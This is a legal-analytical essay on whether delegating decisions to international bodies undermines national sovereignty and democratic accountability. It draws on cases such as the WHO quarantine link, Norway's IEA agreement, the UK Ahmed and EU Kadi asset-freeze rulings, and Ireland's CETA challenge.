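The American withdrawal from the WHO was less final than its announcement suggested. The WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause, as Dawn's *Departing US still owes money, says WHO chief* (2026) reported. When Congress approved membership in 1948, it reserved a right to leave on a year's notice, provided the United States paid its dues for the current year. In a statement published by HHS, Rubio and Kennedy complained that the WHO had not approved the withdrawal and was claiming that the United States owed it money. In May 2026 the other members agreed to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if about $280 million in dues remained unpaid, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*. They apparently still regarded the United States as a member, since a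 country that has left has no votes to suspend.

This dispute has had little effect on what the United States can do at home. It has stopped funding the WHO and recalled its staff, and nobody can force it to send them back. But the WHO still has a place in American law after the withdrawal, because the quarantine definitions refer to the Director-General's decisions whether or not the United States is a member. If their wording is unchanged, a WHO emergency declaration still counts as a public health emergency under section 70.1. To end that link, HHS would have to amend its rule, as the fifteen attorneys general asked it to do in 2022.

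### Norway keeps the decision for itself

Before joining an international body, a state can also protect its freedom to decide. When the IEA began, Norway expected to become a long-term oil exporter. Under the agency's emergency system, an exporter would probably give up more oil than it received, and other governments could vote to let the system run. Rather than join on these terms, Norway signed a separate agreement with the IEA on 7 February 1975.

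*Overeenkomst inzake een Internationaal Energieprogramma* (1975), published in the Dutch treaty gazette, Tractatenblad, reproduces Norway's IEA agreement in English. Under Article 1, Norway "shall" contribute oil to the sharing programme in a serious shortage, but "by decision of the Government". This wording leaves unclear whether Norway can refuse. The IEA's Governing Board resolved the question in March 1975 with a decision that refers to emergencies "in which Norway decides to contribute". Norway must consult the agency whenever it considers activating the emergency measures, but it does not have to supply oil. Amendments to the main IEA treaty do not apply to Norway without its consent, and it can leave on twelve months' notice.

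Norway accepted majority decisions on some matters, such as the agency's budget and its information system for the oil market, and received three votes of its own. Other members can therefore outvote Norway on what data it must report, but not on whether it must send them oil.

Norway's agreement with the IEA lets its government refuse to carry out an IEA decision without breaking any obligation. This protects Norway better than domestic confirmation protects New Zealand, whose ministers would probably breach the treaty by refusing. No treaty clause can prevent allies short of fuel from putting heavy pressure on Norway, and they could still do so.

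In exchange for the freedom to decide during a crisis whether to share its oil, Norway has no automatic claim to other members' oil. The agreement gives it a full member's rights on information and long-term cooperation, but not under the emergency chapters. The arrangement works partly because it is an exception. If every member had this freedom, none could rely on receiving oil in a crisis.

### Consent and the power to take it back

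Hathaway's main reply to the sovereignty objection is that states consent to give international bodies authority and can usually end that authority by withdrawing their consent. On this view, joining the IEA is an exercise of sovereignty, much as signing a contract is an exercise of a person's freedom.

Congress can take such consent back. In 1966 the Security Council ordered an embargo on chrome and other goods from Southern Rhodesia, whose white minority government had declared independence from Britain. President Johnson enforced the embargo under the UN Participation Act. In 1971 Congress passed the Byrd Amendment, which allowed imports of Rhodesian chrome again. Congressman Charles Diggs and other opponents of the imports sued. In *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972), the D.C. Circuit recognised that Congress had put the United States in breach of its UN obligations, but held that Congress could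 override a treaty by statute and that courts could not stop it. Congress restored the embargo in 1977.

*Diggs* is strong evidence that a UN decision does not take away Congress's legal power. The Security Council can issue binding orders to states, yet the United States overrode one in domestic law by passing an ordinary statute, without leaving the UN or amending the Constitution. This would have been harder in a country that had given the Council's decisions constitutional force, and German and Irish courts have set limits on transfers of power of that kind.

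Hathaway accepts that consent leaves some problems unsolved. Voters may change their minds after their government joins, an international body may exceed its authority, and a powerful state may press a weaker one into agreeing. She also asks who consents on the state's behalf. In the United States, the Senate votes on treaties but the House of Representatives does not, so a President and Senate could use a treaty to adopt a policy the House would have rejected. She cites research suggesting that governments are more likely to seek agreements with the International Monetary Fund when more politicians at home can block their plans. She suggests approving more international agreements by majority vote in both chambers, as with ordinary laws.

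The quarantine dispute shows a gap in this remedy, because approving membership in an organisation does not mean approving every use that national officials make of its decisions. Both chambers approved WHO membership in 1948, as Hathaway would recommend, but neither voted on the definitions that HHS added almost seventy years later.

### How common are serious delegations?

Guzman and Landsidle (2008), in *The Myth of International Delegation*, reply that critics greatly exaggerate the problem. Among the examples critics cite most often, they found very few in which states had given an international body important power to make rules or decisions. The two main exceptions were the EU, which they considered the product of unusual circumstances after the Second World War, and the Security Council, whose powers had barely changed in sixty years. Most other delegations were narrow or technical.

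Guzman and Landsidle noted that the International Labour Organization can amend its constitution by a two-thirds majority, but its labour conventions bind only the countries that ratify them. World Trade Organization rules allow majority votes, but members make decisions by consensus. Guzman and Landsidle also cited a study by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos of nearly a hundred international agreements. None of the agreements let an outside body add new rules, and only seven let the member states do so together, sometimes only by unanimous vote.

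This is good evidence against the claim that world government is arriving by stealth, but it is less useful for judging any particular law, because a narrow power can still have severe effects on the people subject to it. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs deals only with drugs, yet its votes can lead to prison sentences in the United States.

A count of powers in treaties also leaves out the force that national law can add to a weak international decision. The WHO's declaration of an emergency is a modest act under the International Health Regulations, but HHS made it a possible condition for detaining people. A researcher who read only the Regulations would not learn this.

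Guzman and Landsidle also argue that the ability to withdraw protects states from changes they dislike, for example when an organisation's members give it sweeping new powers. Withdrawal works well against slow changes to a treaty, such as the WHO amendments, but less well against a decision that the treaty already allows, because the state may have to obey long before it can leave.

### Can repeal come soon enough?

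Leaving the IEA takes twelve months, so a government with 15 days to begin emergency oil measures could not avoid them by leaving. It could refuse only by relying on its domestic law, and refusing would breach its IEA obligations.

Domestic repeal may not be much faster. Congress overrode the Rhodesian embargo almost five years after Johnson began to enforce it. Congress can act more quickly when both parties agree, but the President can veto a repeal, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. A President who supports an international decision can therefore keep it in force against a majority in Congress, even though a simple majority was enough to pass the original law.

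A later repeal may not help the people the decision affects. The passengers from the *Diamond Princess* spent 14 days in quarantine. If a WHO declaration had been the only legal basis for holding them, Congress would almost certainly not have changed the law before they went home. A paint maker that loses its main customers during a two-month ban on T-40 may not win them back when the ban ends.

Hathaway's point about revocation therefore answers the claim that the state has permanently lost its legal power, but not the claim that it had no practical choice when the decision arrived. To answer the second claim, the state must have a choice it can make within the same few days as the decision. Norway has one because its government decides on each contribution. The United States has one for Security Council sanctions, which need an order from the President, but hardly any for drugs that the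 UN commission adds, which the DEA has to control.

The sovereignty objection is strongest when a foreign body makes a decision, it takes effect at once and no national official can stop it. Speed alone does not threaten sovereignty. American presidents issue emergency orders that take effect before Congress can respond, such as orders freezing foreign assets overnight. Critics may call these orders unwise or unlawful, but they do not usually say the country has lost its independence, because an American official made the decision and can reverse it the next day.

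## Who answers to voters for a decision taken abroad?

If an elected government must approve an international decision before it takes effect at home, voters can hold that government responsible. If the decision applies automatically and their own country voted against it, they can blame only the legislature that tied domestic law to the international body's decisions, often decades earlier. British and American experience suggests that these laws give much of the power to ministers and presidents at home, although critics usually worry about it going to foreign officials.

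### The argument from accountability

The accountability objection has four steps:

1. In a democracy, people have reason to accept laws they dislike because they can find out who made them and vote those people out.
2. Voters in one country cannot remove an international official, and their government usually cannot do so alone.
3. Other governments help choose the official or vote on the decision, and some of them are not democratic.
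4. An international decision therefore lacks the authority of a law made at home.

The objection is easier to defend if it requires only some chain of responsibility between voters and the people who make binding decisions. A stricter rule, that voters must be able to remove those people, would let Americans ignore federal judges, who serve for life. Federal judges meet the looser requirement because elected politicians appoint them in public and can change most of the laws they apply. The objection is then that no such chain connects voters to international officials, or that it is too weak.

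McGinnis (2009), in *Medellín and the Future of International Delegation*, adds a concern about agency costs, the losses people suffer when someone who acts for them pursues other aims. He accepts that domestic agencies impose such costs too, since their staff are unelected and the industries with the most at stake may gain control of the agencies. But the White House budget office reviews their draft regulations, and congressional committees question their officials. International bodies are not subject to these checks or to the controls over dismissal, pay and court review that Ku stressed. McGinnis also expects people who choose international careers to favour giving international bodies more power, and he thinks the public will rarely notice, since "Americans know more about what is going on in Washington than Geneva".

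McGinnis compares delegation to international bodies with the New Deal of the 1930s, which moved many decisions from the states to Washington and gave federal agencies wide powers. American courts eventually accepted those agencies, but over time they attached conditions, such as judicial review and a duty to give rational grounds for decisions. McGinnis fears that international bodies will take on similar work without similar conditions. He would still permit delegation, because he thinks problems such as cross-border pollution will probably require it, but he would make approval harder by allowing binding delegations only through treaties, which need two-thirds of the Senate. Other countries that wanted American consent would then have a reason to build checks into the bodies they create.

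A two-thirds vote would show broad support when the United States joined, but it would not help voters who disliked a decision twenty years later. McGinnis also limits his objection to decisions that bind people under American law without further action. If Congress or the President must act first, he considers them directly responsible for the change. His argument therefore applies to a dynamic reference to the Solvents Commission's list, but not to Security Council sanctions, which need a presidential order in the United States.

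Zaring argues in *Sovereignty mismatch and the new administrative law* that delegating to a state government or the President keeps a decision within the American political community, while delegating to a foreign regulator takes the decision-maker out of it. He finds that courts have been more willing to act when an agency gives away its power than when Congress does. The D.C. Circuit overturned a Federal Communications Commission order that passed some of the agency's decisions to state utility commissions, reasoning that when an agency gives power to outsiders, "lines of accountability may blur". The same court later warned that the Coast Guard could not hand its decisions to the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, without clear evidence that Congress intended this.

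Texas and Oklahoma relied on a rule of this kind in the quarantine case, but it does not stop Congress from creating the link itself. Zaring also notes that American agencies normally publish a proposed rule and consider comments on it, whereas international rule-makers offer such protections only occasionally. Alder Coatings might therefore learn of the T-40 ban only after the Commission had voted. The constitutional guarantee of due process would probably give the company limited help because, according to Zaring, courts use it mainly to protect people whom the government has singled out. A person named on a sanctions list has a stronger claim to a hearing than an industry that must follow a general rule.

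### Can voters blame someone at home?

Defenders of these laws reply that each country's delegate takes instructions from its government, which voters can remove. This is a good answer when delegates vote in public and each state can block a decision, but a weaker one when they meet in private, since voters may not know what their own government did.

Voters can also blame the legislature for linking domestic law to the Commission's decisions. This reply is most convincing soon after the vote. The British Parliament passed its United Nations Act in 1946. Sixty years later, ministers were using it to freeze the bank accounts of British residents, and voters could no longer punish the MPs who had passed it. Current members share some responsibility because they could repeal the Act. But legislatures can deal with only a few subjects at a time, and McGinnis points out that an official who knows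 where a repeal bill would stall can ignore what most legislators want.

Some lawyers think the President can act alone to withdraw from a treaty, which would give voters another person to blame. McGinnis calls this power "a blunderbuss rather than a scalpel". He imagines a President who cannot dismiss the head of the Environmental Protection Agency but can abolish the whole Clean Air Act. Using that power would have such serious drawbacks for the President that the agency's head could largely disregard it.

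Domestic institutions can be remote from voters too. Central bankers raise interest rates without asking the public, and their decisions can put people out of work. However, elected politicians usually choose and question them, and a national legislature can normally change its central bank's instructions without asking other countries. The comparison with central banks works best for international bodies with a narrow task and a measurable standard. It fits the IEA's staff, who estimate whether an oil shortage has reached 7%, better than it fits a commission that decides which chemicals to ban.

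Another reply is that people other than a country's own voters also matter. Suppose waste from Alder's plant flows into a river that supplies a town across the border. The townspeople cannot vote in Alder's country, where politicians gain by protecting the plant's jobs, but their government can vote in the Commission. This is a good reason for countries to decide together. However, the town's government may be a dictatorship that trades its vote for a loan, so there is no guarantee that anyone will speak for the town.

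McGinnis accepts that an international body with members from many countries may be harder for one industry to control, much as James Madison argued that a single faction would find it harder to dominate a large republic than a small one. But McGinnis doubts that this is enough, because campaign groups that work across borders face little scrutiny and may not answer even to their own members.

### When other countries outvote the state

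The reply that voters can punish their own government is weakest when the international body decides by majority vote. If Alder's government votes against the ban and loses, voters cannot change the result by replacing it. The United States can be outvoted in this way on the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, where it has no veto. A minister who privately wants the ban can also vote against it once it is certain to pass, then tell Alder's workers that foreigners imposed it. Voters would need to know about the negotiations as well as the vote to detect this.

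The legislature's original decision then matters more, because agreeing to majority voting was the country's last free choice. Voters can fairly blame legislators for knowingly accepting that rule on a narrow subject, but have less reason to blame them for a decision that nobody could have foreseen. The comparison with central banks also becomes weaker, since a legislature that dislikes the results cannot change the Commission's instructions by itself.

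The argument about the town across the border, by contrast, becomes stronger. A veto would let Alder's government block the ban and keep polluting the town's water. Anyone who insists on a veto because it keeps that government answerable to its own voters has to accept this harm to people abroad.

Even a state that can block new decisions may be unable to undo old ones. The UN committee that lists people associated with al-Qaida and the Taliban includes every member of the Security Council and decides by consensus. In 2009 the United Kingdom, a permanent member, asked the committee to remove a man living in Britain from the list. Several states were not ready to agree, so he stayed on it. British voters could have removed their government, but it already supported taking him off the list.

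### Asset freezes by ministerial order

That man, Hani El Sayed Sabaei Youssef, was one of five whose cases led to the clearest judgment on the problem, the UK Supreme Court's *Her Majesty’s Treasury v Mohammed Jabar Ahmed and others* (2010). The case concerned section 1 of the United Nations Act 1946. When the Security Council calls for measures short of armed force, the section lets ministers make whatever order appears "necessary or expedient" to apply them, and the order can create crimes. Ministers must lay each order before Parliament, but neither House votes on it.

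In 1946 politicians expected to need this power against states that were preparing for war, and they wanted it to work quickly. In 1999 a House of Commons committee recommended that both Houses should have to approve each sanctions order. The government refused because rejecting an order would put the country in breach of its international obligations.

From 1999 the Security Council required states to freeze the assets first of the Taliban and then of people and groups that its sanctions committee listed as associates of Osama bin Laden. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Resolution 1373 required states to freeze the assets of people who commit or facilitate terrorist acts, but left each state to identify them. Britain implemented these requirements through two orders in 2006. The Terrorism Order let the Treasury freeze the assets of anyone it had reasonable grounds to suspect of involvement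 in terrorism. The Al-Qaida Order automatically froze the assets of everyone on the UN list.

The freezes were severe and had no time limit. Youssef had been without access to money since September 2005. His family lived on his wife's welfare benefits, which she could spend only on what the Treasury considered basic expenses. Until shortly before the judgment, she had to report every household purchase, including her children's. Another government had asked the UN to list Youssef and withheld its identity from him.

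On 27 January 2010 all seven judges held that the Terrorism Order was beyond the Treasury's powers, and six held that the provision applying the UN list was too. They relied on the principle of legality, under which general words in an Act do not let ministers override fundamental rights. Parliament can override those rights only expressly or by necessary implication. Lord Hoffmann had said in an earlier case that Parliament must "squarely confront what it is doing and accept the political cost".

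Most of the judges thought the Terrorism Order went further than Resolution 1373, which refers to people who commit terrorist acts and does not mention suspects. Lord Rodger considered suspicion a workable test but agreed that Parliament had to decide whether to adopt it. The Al-Qaida Order raised a harder question because it did only what the UN required. It failed because it left people on the list unable to challenge the reasons for their listing in any court, and the 1946 Act did not clearly authorise ministers to do that.

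Lord Hope, who gave the leading judgment, saw a danger in ministers both helping to make Security Council resolutions, through their representative in New York, and deciding how to apply them in Britain. He called it "wholly unacceptable" to give them unlimited discretion over the second task. For example, the British government itself had asked the UN committee to list Mohammed al-Ghabra, another of the five men. Once the committee did so, the government's own order froze his assets automatically, and the government's lawyers argued that the reasons for the listing were irrelevant in a British court. The committee had helped ministers to do something that would have been harder to do openly at home.

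Lord Brown, dissenting on the Al-Qaida Order, asked what a parliamentary vote would have added. The UN Charter obliged Britain to freeze these assets, so he saw no political damage in doing what the country "had no alternative but to do". Lord Rodger replied that, even if this was so, the elected Parliament should make the final decision, and such measures should not pass unnoticed. Lord Brown's point is serious, since voters can hardly blame MPs for approving what they had to approve. But Parliament could legally have refused, much as Congress did when it allowed imports of Rhodesian chrome, and voters would at least have learned from a debate what the freezes did to the families involved.

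### What Parliament changed

The Treasury asked the UK Supreme Court to delay quashing the orders for six to eight weeks, so that banks would keep the accounts frozen while ministers prepared new laws. On 4 February the court refused by six votes to one. Lord Phillips, its President, said that the orders had never been valid and that the court should not take part in a procedure "designed to obfuscate the effect of its judgment". Lord Hope disagreed because he feared that money might reach terrorists in the meantime.

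Ministers introduced a bill the next day. According to the explanatory notes in HM Treasury's *Terrorist Asset-Freezing (Temporary Provisions) Act 2010* (2010), the Commons debated and passed it on 8 February, the Lords did the same on 9 February, and it became law on 10 February. The Act treated the terrorism orders as valid until the end of the year. At the time, the orders covered 33 people and froze about £151,000 in total. The bill's quick passage gives some support to Lord Brown's view that a vote in Parliament would be a formality.

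The permanent law took longer to pass. The government consulted the public for three months, and a general election in May brought a new coalition to power. The coalition's bill still let the Treasury freeze assets on reasonable suspicion, as JUSTICE's *Terrorist Asset Freezing etc Bill House of Lords Committee Stage* pointed out. While the bill was in the Lords, the test for a lasting freeze rose to reasonable belief, and people whose assets the Treasury froze gained a right of appeal in place of the more limited judicial review.

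HM Treasury's *Terrorist Asset-Freezing etc. Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* (2010) set out the other safeguards. The Treasury must consider a freeze necessary to protect the public, and the freeze ends after a year unless the Treasury renews it. Suspicion is enough only for an interim freeze of up to 30 days. The Act also requires quarterly reports to Parliament and created the role of independent reviewer. In the Act's first five years, lasting freezes covered 58 people and organisations, according to HM Treasury's *Post-legislative scrutiny of the Terrorist Asset Freezing etc. Act 2010* (2016). The reviewer persuaded the Treasury to publish the factors it considers when choosing whom to target, and to appoint someone to argue against a freeze at each review meeting.

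In *Terrorist Asset Freezing etc Bill House of Commons Committee Stage*, the civil liberties groups Liberty and JUSTICE called the Lords' amendments minimal and argued that nobody should have their assets frozen indefinitely on untested suspicion or belief. Still, the Act gave suspects and voters more protection than the orders had, and MPs and peers had to defend it in public.

Parliament did much less about the UN list. An EU regulation also required a freeze on the assets of people on that list, although the European Court of Justice had already annulled part of the regulation in the *Kadi* case. In April 2010 ministers made new regulations to enforce it under the European Communities Act 1972, another broadly worded statute. This restored British enforcement of the UN list without a new Act of Parliament. Parliamentary debate had improved the rules where Resolution 1373 let Britain choose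 whom to target and on what evidence, but had little effect where a UN committee had already named the people.

### How often American presidents act alone

American presidents have gained power over international agreements less visibly. In *Presidential Power over International Law* (2009), Hathaway counted more than 3,000 executive agreements between 1980 and 2000, compared with 375 treaties that went to the Senate. She uses "executive agreement" to mean one that the President makes without asking Congress to approve the result. She could identify only nine agreements in those years that both chambers approved after the President had negotiated them.

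Congress often authorized executive agreements in advance. Hathaway estimates that about 80% of those made between 1990 and 2000 relied on such authority, and the rest on the President's own constitutional powers. The figure is rough because she had to infer the legal basis of many agreements from their titles, and her database seems to hold only about half of all American agreements. Many agreements are routine, such as one on energy labels for office equipment, but those reported in 2008 included one with China on the safety of drugs and medical devices. The public usually sees the text only after an agreement has taken effect.

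Most of these agreements are commitments between governments and delegate no power to an international body, so the numbers do not measure how much power has gone abroad. They are more useful for judging the reply that voters can blame the legislature. Hathaway found that Congress gave up its power in small steps, which left members free to work on subjects more likely to win them votes. By the time the effects of these steps had built up, few of the members who had agreed to them were still in office.

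The President's veto makes this power hard to take back. Congress once wrote some statutes so that it could block presidential action without the President's signature, but the Supreme Court ended this practice in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Voters can still punish the President, but only to a limited extent, because a President can win re-election only once and faces no further election during a second term.

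Supporters of presidential freedom argue that it produces better agreements. Hathaway replies, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, that a negotiator who needs the legislature's approval can credibly refuse terms that one free to sign anything might have to accept. She proposes that the government publish many planned agreements and invite comments before they become binding, much as agencies do with new regulations. The same rule could apply to votes in international bodies. If the American delegate to the Solvents Commission had to publish a position on T-40 before the vote, Alder's workers could object in time and would know afterwards whether their government had supported the ban.

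## What limits do constitutions outside the United States set?

The constitutions of Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands all let the state give powers to international bodies, but with different limits. German law reserves certain decisions for parliament. The Irish Supreme Court has objected to a foreign tribunal whose awards Irish courts would have to enforce almost automatically. The Dutch constitution requires little more than a vote in parliament. EU courts will not uphold a law that copies a UN sanctions list if the law violates basic rights. In China, political bodies decide whether a treaty is constitutional, so an objector has almost no chance of winning in court.

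### What the German parliament must keep

Under Article 24 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, parliament can transfer powers to international organisations by ordinary statute, and Germany can join systems of collective security such as the UN. Article 23, which covers transfers to the EU, also requires the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the state governments. If the transfer changes the substance of the constitution, it needs two-thirds majorities in both chambers. In 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down Germany's approval of a European patent court because it lacked that majority in the Bundestag, the elected chamber, where only about 35 members had been present and all had voted in favour.

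The court's Lisbon judgment, published as the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the judgment of the Second Senate of 30 June 2009* (2009), is its fullest account of what parliament may not give away. Members of the Bundestag and others had challenged the Treaty of Lisbon, which widened the EU's powers. The judges first rejected the broadest form of the sovereignty objection. They wrote that joining the EU or the UN is not "submission to alien powers", because the states bind themselves voluntarily and on equal terms.

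They then require any transfer to be precise. Parliament may not grant a "blanket empowerment", especially one whose exercise binds people directly under national law. The international body must not be able to enlarge its own powers. Germany must also be able to take the powers back, and the other members may not stop it from leaving.

The Solvents Commission could probably meet these conditions if its treaty let it ban only industrial solvents that cause cancer. It would fail if the commissioners could extend their own remit to any chemical they considered dangerous. The conditions do not require a static reference, because the judges accepted that a statute approving a treaty can only outline a programme and that the new institutions will form their own opinions.

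The Lisbon Treaty also let governments replace unanimity with majority voting in some fields without a new treaty. A national parliament could object, but if it did nothing the change could go ahead. The court held that the German parliament's silence was not enough. Parliament must normally pass a statute before the German government agrees to such a change, although another form of approval is enough where the treaty already defines the field closely. Because the law on parliament's role did not provide for this, Germany could not complete ratification until parliament had passed a law that did.

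The judges named five areas in which losing control is especially sensitive for a democracy: criminal law, the use of force, taxing and spending, social policy, and cultural matters such as schools and family law. They still let the EU act in these areas to some extent. In criminal law, for example, they allowed common rules for particular cross-border problems under strict conditions. A ban on T-40 enforced by prison sentences would therefore face closer scrutiny than one enforced by withdrawing a factory's permit.

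The court was stricter about armed force. The Bundestag must approve each deployment of German troops abroad, and it cannot transfer that decision even to the EU. The US Congress, by contrast, was willing in 1945 to approve troops for the UN Security Council once, in advance.

The court chose these areas because, it argued, political debate still depends on a shared language, history and culture, so voters can best follow and control such decisions at home. This reasoning fits school curricula well but is less convincing for a crime such as dumping waste in a river that crosses a border, because the people harmed may live in another country and speak another language.

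German voters can raise the accountability objection in court. The Basic Law protects their right to elect the Bundestag, and the Federal Constitutional Court reads this as a right to elect a parliament that still decides important matters. A voter can therefore challenge a transfer of parliament's powers without showing the kind of concrete injury that Texas and Oklahoma lacked in the quarantine case.

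Only Germany's Federal Constitutional Court may declare an EU act inapplicable in Germany, either because the EU has exceeded its powers or because the act violates the unamendable core of the Basic Law. In 2020 the court held that the European Central Bank (ECB) had exceeded its powers by buying government bonds without showing that the purchases were proportionate. Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part unless the ECB showed this within three months. The ECB supplied documents, the German government and parliament accepted them, and the purchases continued.

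### When may a German statute follow someone else's rules?

The Federal Constitutional Court has also considered dynamic references in ordinary statutes, mostly to rules made inside Germany or by the EU. In a 1978 decision about notaries' fees, it reasoned that when one lawmaker refers to another's future rules, it transfers lawmaking power without saying so. The court did not forbid such references, but it allows them less readily when they affect basic rights or when the legislature cannot foresee what the other lawmaker will do.

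In 1983, a German court considered a state law that tied former miners' benefits to future agreements between employers and unions. The court objected that a legislature may not subject citizens to rules that private parties will write in future. Its reasoning is close to that of the American decision in *Carter Coal*, though the German court was more concerned with whether the legislature could foresee the rules than with whether the parties were competitors.

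The court is strictest about criminal laws. One German statute made it an offence to break EU rules on beef labelling, but let a ministry specify which breaches counted. In 2016 the court struck the offence down because parliament must decide what is punishable, and people must be able to tell from the law what that is. In 2020 it upheld a similar offence in food law, which described the punishable conduct more clearly. A German ban on T-40 would therefore be more likely to survive review if parliament defined the offence and penalty and the Commission supplied only the names of solvents that met a stated test. The court would probably strike down an offence of breaking "any rule the Commission adopts".

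American courts look for guidance for the rule-maker. The German cases require this too, but they also require that someone who might go to prison can find and understand the rule. Alder's managers could check a published list of solvents in an afternoon, but would struggle to follow a chain of references through several international documents.

### Rights that a UN list cannot override

In the autumn of 2001 a Security Council committee added Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and the Sweden-based Al Barakaat International Foundation to its list of associates of Osama bin Laden and al-Qaida. According to Statewatch (2008), Al Barakaat was part of a network that Somalis abroad used to send money home. The EU copied the committee's list into a regulation that applied directly in every member state, so banks across the EU had to freeze Kadi's and Al Barakaat's funds. Neither had seen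 the evidence or had a chance to answer it.

Yassin Abdullah Kadi and the Al Barakaat International Foundation sued over an EU regulation that froze their assets to carry out a UN Security Council decision. In 2005 the EU's lower court largely refused to help. Because the UN Charter obliged member states to carry out the Security Council's decisions, the court would check the regulation only against a small set of rules that bind even the Security Council. The European Court of Justice reversed this on appeal in *Yassin Abdullah Kadi and Al Barakaat International Foundation v Council and Commission* (2008). The judges held that every EU regulation must respect the basic rights in EU law, even if it only repeats a UN decision. They annulled the freeze on both because neither had been told the reasons for it or been able to challenge them effectively in court. They also found that the freeze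 unjustifiably restricted Kadi's right to property.

The judges specified that they were reviewing the EU's regulation, not the Security Council's resolution. They also kept the freezes in place for a time. The EU had three months to give reasons before the annulment became final, according to Agence Europe's *Council must explain grounds for inclusions on list of persons and organisations* (2008).

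The distinction between the regulation and the resolution is sound in law, but it did little to help EU governments. They would have broken the UN Charter by releasing Kadi's money, and EU law by keeping it frozen without giving reasons. Defenders of the lower court could also argue that sanctions work only if every country applies them, since money moves to wherever a court has lifted the freeze. The reply is that the Security Council could remove the conflict by giving people on its list a fair hearing, which no European court could do for it.

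The EU tried to comply by sending Kadi a short summary of the UN committee's reasons and considering his comments, but it kept the freeze. He sued again and won in 2010, and the Court of Justice upheld that result in July 2013. It ruled that if someone on the list disputes the reasons, EU authorities must produce information or evidence to support at least one of them. Judges can look at secret material without showing all of it to the person. In Kadi's case, one reason was too vague, and nothing before the court supported the others. The UN committee had already taken him off its list in October 2012, after eleven years.

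The UN procedure changed during these years, though *Kadi* was only one source of pressure. In 2006 the Security Council created an office where people could request removal. In 2009 it added an Ombudsperson, who gathers information, speaks to the person and reports to the committee. Since 2011 the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days, unless every committee member agrees to keep the name or a member refers the case to the full Council.

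A single objection within the committee, like those that kept Hani Youssef on the list, is therefore no longer enough to block a removal. As with the IEA's oil trigger, the outcome stands unless enough governments act against it. But the Ombudsperson deals only with the list for al-Qaida and Islamic State, depends on governments to share their evidence, and cannot overrule the Council. The Court of Justice still held in 2013 that the UN procedure did not give people the protection of a court.

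The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU and covers more countries, took a similar approach in a case against Switzerland, which now applies changes to UN sanctions lists automatically. Swiss courts had refused to examine why the Security Council listed Khalaf Al-Dulimi, an Iraqi whom it linked to Saddam Hussein's government. In 2016 the European court held that a national court must at least make sure that a listing is not arbitrary before it allows the state to confiscate someone's property.

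These judgments protect the person affected, but none would have prevented the Security Council from choosing sanctions or the EU from copying them by regulation. A clear Act of Parliament could have cured the defect that the UK Supreme Court found in *Ahmed*. The EU legislature could not have resolved Kadi's complaint in the same way, because it cannot override the basic rights that the Court of Justice enforces.

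Rights-based review is also less useful to a company like Alder, because a general ban on T-40 involves no accusation against it. Alder would have to argue that the ban restricts its property or business too severely, and courts usually give lawmakers wide latitude on such questions.

### Irish courts and the investment tribunals

Ireland's Supreme Court considered the power to decide disputes. CETA, the trade agreement that the EU and Canada signed in 2016, would let Canadian investors bring claims against EU countries before special tribunals, which can award damages but cannot strike down a law. Hogan (2022), in *Costello v The Government of Ireland, Ireland and the Attorney General*, explained why such awards can matter to a parliament. After Germany decided in 2011 to close its nuclear power stations, the Swedish state company Vattenfall claimed about €4.7 billion under a different treaty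 and eventually settled for €1.4 billion.

Most of CETA has applied provisionally since September 2017, but the tribunals cannot start until every EU country has ratified the agreement. Ten had not done so as of December 2025, according to *Arbitration (Amendment) Bill 2025* (Gupta, 2025), a briefing for the Irish parliament. Ireland's government planned to ratify after a vote in the Dáil, the lower house, whose approval the constitution requires when a treaty may cost public money. Patrick Costello, a Green Party member of the Dáil, argued that only a referendum to amend the constitution could authorise the tribunals.

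He lost in the High Court in 2021 but won in the Supreme Court in November 2022, by four votes to three. The main problem was section 25 of Ireland's Arbitration Act 2010, which Parliament had written for conventional arbitration. It would have required the High Court to enforce a CETA award almost automatically, even if the award conflicted with basic principles of the constitution. Justice Hogan, one of the majority, thought this incompatible with an article that reserves the administration of justice to judges appointed under the constitution.

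Hogan pointed out that voters had specifically approved Ireland's earlier departures from that rule, for the EU, the International Criminal Court and the cross-border bodies created by the Belfast Agreement of 1998. He also feared that if parliament could set up such tribunals for foreign investors, as the government argued, it could do the same in large areas of domestic law and so deprive the courts of much of their role.

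His third concern is closer to the Solvents Commission. CETA's Joint Committee of the EU and Canada can issue interpretations that bind the tribunals. Hogan called this "a form of quasi-legislation", because the committee could change what the agreement means without a vote in the Dáil. He found that it violated the constitution's guarantee of democracy. His own view does not establish what the court as a whole would decide about an international body that makes rules.

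Doyle (2023) argues in *Constitutional Identity, Legal Autonomy, and Sovereignty* that no single ground of unconstitutionality had majority support. Three of the four majority judges thought a change to the Arbitration Act would solve the problem, while the fourth, Justice Charleton, thought no statute could. Doyle also complains that the judges never explained coherently how a future award might damage Ireland's constitutional identity. He expects the government to conduct foreign relations much as before.

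Earlier Irish cases give a clearer rule about policy. In *Crotty v An Taoiseach* (1987), the Supreme Court stopped the government from ratifying part of a European treaty that would have committed Ireland to coordinate foreign policy with other member states. In *Pringle v Government of Ireland* (2012), it allowed Ireland to join a financial rescue fund for eurozone countries. As Doyle explains, the majority held that a treaty may restrict what Ireland does in future, but may not give an international organisation the power to make policy. This is close to the distinction between a commitment and a delegation. On that reasoning, Ireland could promise by treaty to ban T-40, but might need a referendum before letting the Commission decide which solvents to ban.

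### The Irish cure

Hogan said Ireland could ratify if Parliament gave the High Court express power to refuse to enforce an award that materially compromised Ireland's constitutional identity, the fundamental principles of its constitutional order, or its duty to uphold EU law. Two others in the majority agreed, as did the three dissenters, who had found no defect. Six of the seven judges therefore supported the change, although only four had found it necessary.

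Parliament followed this advice closely. The Oireachtas' *Arbitration (Amendment) Act 2026* (2026), which the President signed on 17 June 2026, requires an investor to get the High Court's permission to enforce an award, and bars enforcement of any award that "would compromise" the constitutional order of the state or the autonomy of EU law. The Act omits Hogan's word "materially", so a judge might read it as allowing refusal more readily than his wording would. The High Court's decision is final unless the Supreme Court agrees to hear an appeal.

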